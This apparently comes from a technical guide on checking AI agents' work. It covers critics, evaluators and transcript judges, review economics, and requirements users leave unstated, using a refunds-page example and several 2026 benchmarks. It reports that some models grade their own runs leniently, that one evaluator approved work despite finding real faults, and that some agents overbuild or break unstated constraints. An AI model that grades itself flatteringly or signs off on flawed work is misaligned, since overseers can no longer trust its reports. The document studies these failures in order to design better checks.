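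Using the same model as both worker and judge is a bigger problem with some models than with others. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, compared the scores two models gave their own runs with the scores other judges gave those runs, adjusting for each judge's general strictness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than other judges did, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard, while the difference for Grok 4.5 was 0.11 points.

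Adding an ordinary reviewer doesn't always help. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), an agent wrote code, a separate model reviewed it, and the agent edited it once. The agent solved 77% of the programming problems with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers, but neither score differed from its score without review by more than noise. Qiu and Gill suggest that a single reviewer may approve everything without checking, or list trivial complaints and miss the real fault. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' critics had to run tests and give evidence, which may explain why they did better.

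Adding critics also raised that study's Terminal-Bench score, from 62.7% with one critic to 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. An objection from any one critic sent the work back to the agent. Having a single critic check again after the repairs gave 65.6%. In OSReward, by contrast, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point better than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same runs. For sign-off, one critic's concrete evidence of a fault should outweigh any number of approvals.

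### Anthropic's evaluator

Anthropic engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran's harness has, besides the planning agent described earlier, a generator that builds the software and an evaluator that tests it. He separated these roles because agents asked to assess their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

In the first version, the generator proposed the criteria for each stage, covering what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. This gave the evaluator a more active role than Anthropic's earlier feature list did, since it could object to a weak test before any code existed. After each stage, the evaluator clicked through the running application and checked its interfaces and database. It failed the stage if any of four scores fell below a fixed threshold.

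Separating the roles wasn't enough to make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real problems, then justified approving the work anyway. It also tended to test only the obvious cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its prompt. He needed several rounds of this before its grading seemed reasonable. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

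He compared the full harness with a single agent on the retro game maker. The single agent's application looked acceptable, but the game itself didn't respond to input. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. This is one comparison by the system's designer, and it doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the harness also had a planner and built a much larger application.

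When Rajasekaran dropped the stages with Opus 4.6, he moved the evaluator to the end of the build. In a music production program that cost $124 to make, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, a core feature in the specification, and that the record button captured no sound. He concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task exceeds what the model can reliably do alone, and that this limit changes with each new model.

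Criteria that both agents accept can be narrower than what the user asked for, so the evaluator should compare each criterion with the request before agreeing to it.

### Judges that only read the transcript

OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, a feature of an open-source toolkit for coding agents, uses a simpler separate judge. After each run, the judge reads the objective and the conversation transcript. It returns a probability that the objective is provably complete, a yes-or-no verdict, and a description of what is missing. The harness sends that description back to the agent and starts another run, with a default limit of ten audits. If the harness can't parse the judge's answer, it treats the work as incomplete.

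The judge can be the same model as the worker, as in OpenHands' example. It looks for evidence such as file contents and test output, but it can't open a file or run a test. Claude Code has a similar `/goal` command. According to Anthropic's documentation, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn, at a cost that is typically negligible. It doesn't call tools either, so Anthropic advises users to write conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate.

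These judges can catch missing evidence. Given the full refunds request, one could notice that nobody had tried the download from an account that should be refused, or that no draft had gone to the user. But a judge can't open the CSV and find the test accounts in it. If the transcript contains only the export subagent's report that its total matches the refund records, the judge could at most demand evidence for R3, and only if the objective includes that rule.

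Anthropic also offers a separate grader for agents that run on its platform. The grader has its own context window so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. It checks the result against a rubric that the developer writes. The agent then receives an explanation of which criteria passed or failed and can try again, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*. The developer could include the original request word for word in the rubric, beside the checklist.

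### Choosing a checker by cost and stakes

A review pays for itself on average when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *r* is the share of wrong results that the review turns into right ones (minus any right results it spoils), *L* is the loss from delivering a wrong result, and *c* is the cost of the review and repairs.

The results of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues imply that *r* was between 13% and 23% for their critics. On Terminal-Bench, for example, the best critic design cut the 44.9% failure rate by 9.5 percentage points. Suppose a review adds $1 to a $4 merged job, and one job in ten is wrong. With *r* at 20%, the review pays off if a wrong result would cost more than $50. The true *r* for forgotten requirements may be higher, because many benchmark failures come from problems the agent can't solve at all. In the PIVOT experiments, agents went on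 to meet most of the shopping constraints they had missed once they had an exact list of them.

It also makes sense to concentrate checks where they are likely to matter. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checked only 3.43% of one coding agent's steps during a run and raised the share of problems solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost. Checking every step added substantial cost without consistent gains.

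The following rule starts with the cheapest check and adds others as the stakes rise.

| Situation | Who checks | Likely extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| A program can test the item | A program, every time | Usually small |
| Mistakes are easy to undo, and the model usually does this kind of work well | The worker, item by item, or a judge that reads the transcript | Small |
| The result merges several parts, or other people will rely on it | One critic with the original request and a copy of the result it can run | 0–25% in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' tests |
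| A mistake would be expensive or hard to undo | A second critic, preferably a different and capable model, or another review after repairs, followed by a person's approval | About 30% more than with one critic, plus the person's time |

The refunds page belongs in the third row. Programs can compare the totals and the schema, and one critic can check the remaining items on the preview copy. The user has to approve the draft anyway. If the same figures triggered payments, the fourth row would apply.

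## Requirements the user never stated

Suppose the orchestrator has repaired the export, confirmed that non-manager accounts can't download it, and sent the user a draft. All seven checklist items now pass, and the page and the CSV both total 124,000. But that total adds 84,000 dollars to 40,000 euros. The refunds table stores each amount in the currency the customer paid in and lists the currency in a separate column, and the query summed the amounts without reading that column. The company reports in dollars. At an assumed rate of 1.10 dollars per euro, the correct total is 84,000 + (40,000 × 1.10), or 128,000 dollars.

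The published total would be about 3% too low. If all the euro refunds come from one region that has no dollar refunds, that region's total would be 9% too low. Errors of that size don't look odd in a draft, so the user may well approve it.

### Why rereading can't find the error

The test-account rule was in the user's message, and the orchestrator failed to pass it on. The message doesn't mention currency at all, so rereading it can't put currency on the checklist. *HiddenLens* (2026), which describes a tool for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements, defines the gap formally. Let *W* be everything a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy to implement a request correctly, and *E* the part of *W* that the request states. The hidden assumptions are then

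*A* = *W* \ *E*

which means everything in *W* that isn't in *E*. An ambiguous condition belongs to *E*, because the request contains it but allows more than one reading. "Monthly" is ambiguous in this sense, and a careful reader can at least notice the problem. No word in the refunds request would prompt the same reader to ask about currency.

If every checklist item must quote the user's words, the checklist can cover at most *E*. That rule keeps out invented requirements, but it also means that seven passes out of seven don't show whether the work meets *A*. The sign-off evidence makes this gap harder to see. The page and the CSV agree because they share a source, and the fresh query that confirmed R1 added dollars to euros, as the original query did.

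R1 arguably fails after all. The sum of 84,000 dollars and 40,000 euros isn't 124,000 in either currency, so the page doesn't really show a refund total. But a checker would only conclude this after finding out that the table contains two currencies.

### Where the missing condition can be found

An agent can find the currency rule in the working environment. The table has a currency column, and the sales page, which the user mentioned only for its colours, shows figures in dollars.

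Other conditions follow from common norms. If the export had listed every refund below the monthly totals, with the customer's name beside it, all seven items would still have passed. But most people would expect a file of monthly totals to leave out customers' names. Backward tracing could catch this because no item asks for the names, but it can't catch a missing conversion, which leaves nothing in the result to trace.

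Only the user knows some conditions, such as whether "monthly" refers to the order date or the payment date. An accountant might want the payment date, while a product manager comparing refunds with sales might want the order date. The database contains both dates, so the orchestrator can discover that "monthly" is ambiguous but can't determine which date the user wants.

Parts of a single condition can also fall into different groups. The database shows that the euros need converting, but perhaps only the user knows whether to use the rate on the day of each refund or the year's average.

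### A benchmark of discoverable requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in February 2026 on 205 short requests to an agent operating a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each use one earbud to listen to a podcast. An agent that only connects the AirPods has done what the user said, but each person would hear only one stereo channel, and the phone's balance is set far to the right. The agent also has to switch to mono sound, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the mono setting changes.

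The agent can find all this out. It receives the request and a list of apps and settings with their available actions, some of which only read the current state. It can't ask the user anything or see the rules for how the phone behaves, such as the pause, but it can observe the effects of those rules. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone from a written specification. A run passes only if it meets every criterion on a hidden rubric.

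Two experts checked that each requirement was discoverable and that other people would share the expectation. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one met every criterion. Each scenario was therefore solvable, but the pass rates are for deliberately hard scenarios, not everyday requests.

The last three rows of the table show pass rates for models that appear only in the benchmark's later leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence* (2026). The other rows show pass rates for some of the original models.

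| Model | All | Unstated goals | Irreversible actions | Privacy and security | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 48.3% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 45.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 53.2% | 50.0% | 53.6% | 58.7% | 51.5% |
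| Claude Opus 4.7, high effort | 45.9% | 38.6% | 55.4% | 52.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The best pass rate was 48.3% in the original study and 53.2% on the later leaderboard. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro both scored below GPT-5.2 Pro. But the overall figures have margins of error of about 7 points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The figures for individual categories are less certain because they come from smaller samples.

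Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful runs and found that a common fault was acting on what was already visible without looking further. The leaderboard partly supports this. Opus 4.6 took nearly six steps per scenario, while the standard GPT-5.4 took four and passed 27.3%. But the small model Gemma 3n E4B took about five and passed only 4.9%, so extra steps help only if the agent knows what to look for.

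Strong models also miss unstated requirements. In one scenario, a user asked to delete old interview recordings, but two of the four old files were attached to unfinished reminders. According to Labelbox, Gemini 3 Flash checked the reminders and kept those two files, while GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 4.6 considered only the dates and deleted all four.

### Results from the newest models

For models released later in 2026, the closest evidence comes from software engineering. In *sudo L7*, Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) collected 60 deliberately underspecified requests of the kind senior engineers receive, such as "Make this faster". In one, the user wants a typo fixed in a configuration file for cloud servers. The fix takes one line, but deploying it could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The rubric requires the agent to notice this and warn the user before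 deployment.

On the November 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6%, GPT-6 Astra passed 31.1%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. Fable 5.1 had passed only 32.2%, so progress can be fast. These rates aren't comparable with those for the simulated iPhone, because each task started from a leading model's failure and an agent could also fail through bad code or an overstated report. Even the strongest current models can't be trusted to notice every condition that an experienced engineer would.

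Two other studies give different estimates of how many failures come from conditions the user left out. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied 163 real bug reports and feature requests and found an average of 4.53 points per request that mattered to the implementation but weren't fully stated. For example, in one report, importing a tab-separated file strips spaces even when the user has turned trimming off. The report doesn't mention that the fix must leave the import of comma-separated files unchanged. In 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, the agent failed mainly because it didn't work out such points. Some of those failures may have been unavoidable, because the researchers derived the points partly from the developers' discussion and final code, which the agents didn't have.

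In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users rewrote 74 web tasks in their own words, often leaving details out. When the rewritten version scored lower than the original, requirements the user never raised were the only cause in 17.1% of cases. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got it wrong. The share of losses from unraised requirements varied with the type of user, at 22.9% for the simulated older users and 6.2% for the experts.

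### What agents do when information is missing

*AM-Bench* isolates the effect of incomplete instructions by changing the instructions and keeping the task the same. In October 2026, it tested 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six incomplete ones. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if it completed the task and obeyed the original constraints, including any the agent hadn't been told about.

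The last column estimates how much the agents' questions could have helped. Nobody answered them during the test, so for each run in which the agent asked a question, the researchers replaced the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| Instructions | Completed | Succeeded | Estimated gain in success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | |
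| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | +6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | +6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | +3.1 points |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

When the instructions left out a constraint, agents completed as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but every completed run broke the missing constraint. The study's design partly explains these violations, since the tasks include tools that break the rules, and an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it couldn't know. Still, the result shows that a completion rate is a poor way to detect missing constraints.

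Agents also seldom asked about missing constraints. No run succeeded without the constraint, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked something in only about 4% of those runs, if the tasks involved were of typical difficulty. Agents can keep working when a constraint is missing, whereas a missing goal stops them and prompts a question. The refunds query likewise still runs when it adds euros to dollars.

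How often an agent asks also depends on its harness. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

Research reports can hide the gap in the same way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write long answers with citations. To see what people leave out, the team compared three junior researchers' 176 first attempts at a question with the versions that finally worked. The first attempts most often lacked the scope (such as a time, place or population), precise terms, or preferences about the answer. The team then removed such details from questions in three benchmarks and scored each answer against the original question.

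Removing all three kinds of detail lowered scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they accompany, did not change significantly. The answers were as well supported as before but often addressed a broader or different question. One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned the surgery, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

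On these most incomplete questions, the agents neither asked for clarification nor stated an assumption in 48% to 93% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, and the two smaller agents asked in at most 2%.

Some omissions did no harm. One question no longer specified moderate-to-severe eczema, but the answer covered those cases anyway and kept its full score. An agent that asked about every gap would therefore ask many questions whose answers would not change the result.

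### Looking around before writing the checklist

The orchestrator can discover the two currencies without asking anyone. Before writing the checklist, it can list the columns of the refunds table and the distinct values in each column that has only a few. The list would show both USD and EUR in the currency column. The orchestrator can also open the sales page and note its units, date range and rounding as well as its colours.

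*AURA* (2026) measured the benefit of looking up context in simulated scenes, where an agent could learn people's availability, feelings and unspoken goals only by using special tools. On 100 questions, an agent that answered literally scored an average of 0.223 out of 1 for covering the user's unstated need. An agent that used the tools without first inferring the user's intent scored 0.733, and one that did both scored 0.804. Most of the benefit thus came with using the tools. The added benefit of inferring intent was also less dependable. In a smaller test, it shrank to an amount that could be due to chance when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt.

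Searching for unstated requirements takes time and can fail. In *AM-Bench*, agents with ambiguous or missing context used 66,600 more tokens per run than agents with complete instructions, and still succeeded much less often. *AM-Bench* suggests that locating and comparing possible data sources may explain part of the increase. It makes sense to limit the search to what the request touches, here one table, one existing page and any written reporting rules.

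### Standing lists of common expectations

Inspecting the database won't reveal that an exported file shouldn't contain customers' names, since the database holds the names and the export can read them. A team can keep a list of unstated requirements like this one for each kind of work. For financial reports, the list might cover currency, time zone, which date assigns an amount to a month, rounding, missing records and personal data.

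*From Chat to Interview* (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea. Its system, OntoAgent, interviews the user using a structured record of what people commonly want. It scored 0.74 for uncovering unstated requirements about interaction, 0.64 for content and 0.55 for style. Two baseline interviewers that improvised their questions scored below 0.01 on style because they almost never asked about it.

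The categories should not be chosen by frequency alone. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) sorted the hidden assumptions in 180 generated programs into six categories. Assumptions about checking the input appeared in 86% of the tasks, and assumptions about security appeared in 3%. But a program that stores passwords using outdated MD5 hashing can pass every functional test and still be unsafe.

A standing list can also bring back the invented requirements that the extraction rules were meant to exclude. An orchestrator that finds "time zone" on the list might build a time-zone selector nobody wants. Each entry should be something to look into, and should become a requirement only if the environment, a clear norm or the user supports it. If all the refunds are in dollars, the orchestrator can dismiss the currency entry in a few seconds.

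### Asking the user

An agent has to ask the user whether refunds belong to the month of the order or the month of the payment. Two experiments show how hard it is for agents to ask the right questions.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's written brief into the setup for a program that computes the shape of a part. When the researchers let the main model ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings without making any correct reading wrong. But it also asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were already complete. The researchers then limited questions to items the agent had marked as assumed. This eliminated those 45 questions but also lost three correct outcomes, because the agent failed to ask about items it had marked.

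In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its completion score, which went from 0.434 to 0.421 on the rewritten requests and from 0.583 to 0.472 on tasks that required an action and kept their original wording. The second drop is partly due to the scoring, because the simulated user answered with new constraints that the checker didn't account for. Even so, requiring agents to start every job with a question seems like a poor rule.

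*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) recommends asking the user when the answer would change what happens next. For the refunds page, the orchestrator can test this by calculating the totals by order date and again by payment date. If the figures are nearly the same, it can choose one date and mention the choice. If a large sum moves from one month to another, it should ask, preferably before the subagents start and in the same message as any other open question. A question also deserves priority if a wrong guess would lead to an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or emailing customers.

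### Declaring assumptions at delivery

An agent can also pick an answer and tell the user what it picked. This doesn't interrupt anyone, and it covers only choices the agent has made, whereas a question asked in advance may be about a choice that never comes up.

Models differ a good deal in whether they tell the user what they have assumed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's more often filled the gaps silently. The paper illustrates the harm with a user without a car who books accommodation from a travel plan before discovering that the plan depends on driving.

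An agent can declare only the assumptions it recognises. Wu had models list the hidden assumptions in generated code and compared the lists with 676 annotated ones, an average of 3.8 per task. The best F1 score was 0.816. When a match also required naming the same design decision, the best open model scored only 0.66. An agent's list of declared assumptions is therefore likely to be incomplete.

There is also no good evidence that stating an assumption improves the work itself. In three of four conditions in Wen and colleagues' experiments, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that noticed no gap in the request. Agents probably noticed the gap more often when it was serious, so this doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also leave out the main benefit, which is that the user can correct a wrong assumption.

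That benefit depends on timing. A user who learns after publication that the page mixes currencies has to correct figures that managers have already used. R7 helps here, since the orchestrator has to send a draft anyway and can put a short note at the top:

> All amounts are in US dollars. I converted €40,000 of refunds at 1.10 dollars per euro. I counted each refund in the month it was paid. Counting by order date would change December most, by $3,100.

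The note should include only choices that affect the figures or would surprise the user. A list of thirty assumptions, mostly about file encoding, would make the one about currency easy to miss.

### Judging what the user asked or what the user meant

People who design checks for agents disagree about whether an agent should answer for conditions nobody stated. Some would judge only the request, which they consider fairer because two reasonable checkers can infer different expectations from the same message, and an agent could fail for not guessing which one would grade it. An agent that infers requirements can also do work the user didn't want. In another *sudo L7* task, the user of a charity app asked whether people could split a donation among several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure and tested them with 267 passing tests, although the app already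 had the feature and the agent had come across the code for it.

The opposing argument is that people always leave things out and expect a competent worker to fill them in. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* criticises existing benchmarks for giving models overly detailed prompts, and its own coding benchmark requires agents to infer from context what a project's maintainer wants. Few people would excuse a worker who saw the currency column and added the numbers anyway, even if nobody had mentioned euros.

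Heiner and colleagues include both kinds of task because testing only hidden dangers would favour an agent that is suspicious of everything, while testing only harmless requests would favour one that never looks beyond the wording. Their published results don't show whether the two failures have the same cause. An agent that accepts requests without examining them could make both mistakes, but training an agent to be more careful could instead make it more likely to overdo things.

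The rubric for the server task rewards warning the user that a one-line fix could replace a load balancer. For the donation task, it rewards pointing out that the feature already exists and asking what is missing. Neither task requires the agent to build anything the user didn't ask for. This suggests that agents should be responsible for noticing and reporting unstated conditions, while the user decides on most of the extra work.

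A team can keep inferred conditions on a separate list from R1 to R7, with the reason for each. For the refunds page, the list would include that amounts must be in dollars because the sales page uses dollars, that the CSV must not contain customers' names because managers need only the totals, and that the date basis is awaiting an answer. The orchestrator can convert the currency and leave out the names without permission, then report both changes with the draft, since they follow from strong evidence and are easy to reverse. It shouldn't mark the page complete while the date question is open, unless the two ways of counting give practically the same figures.
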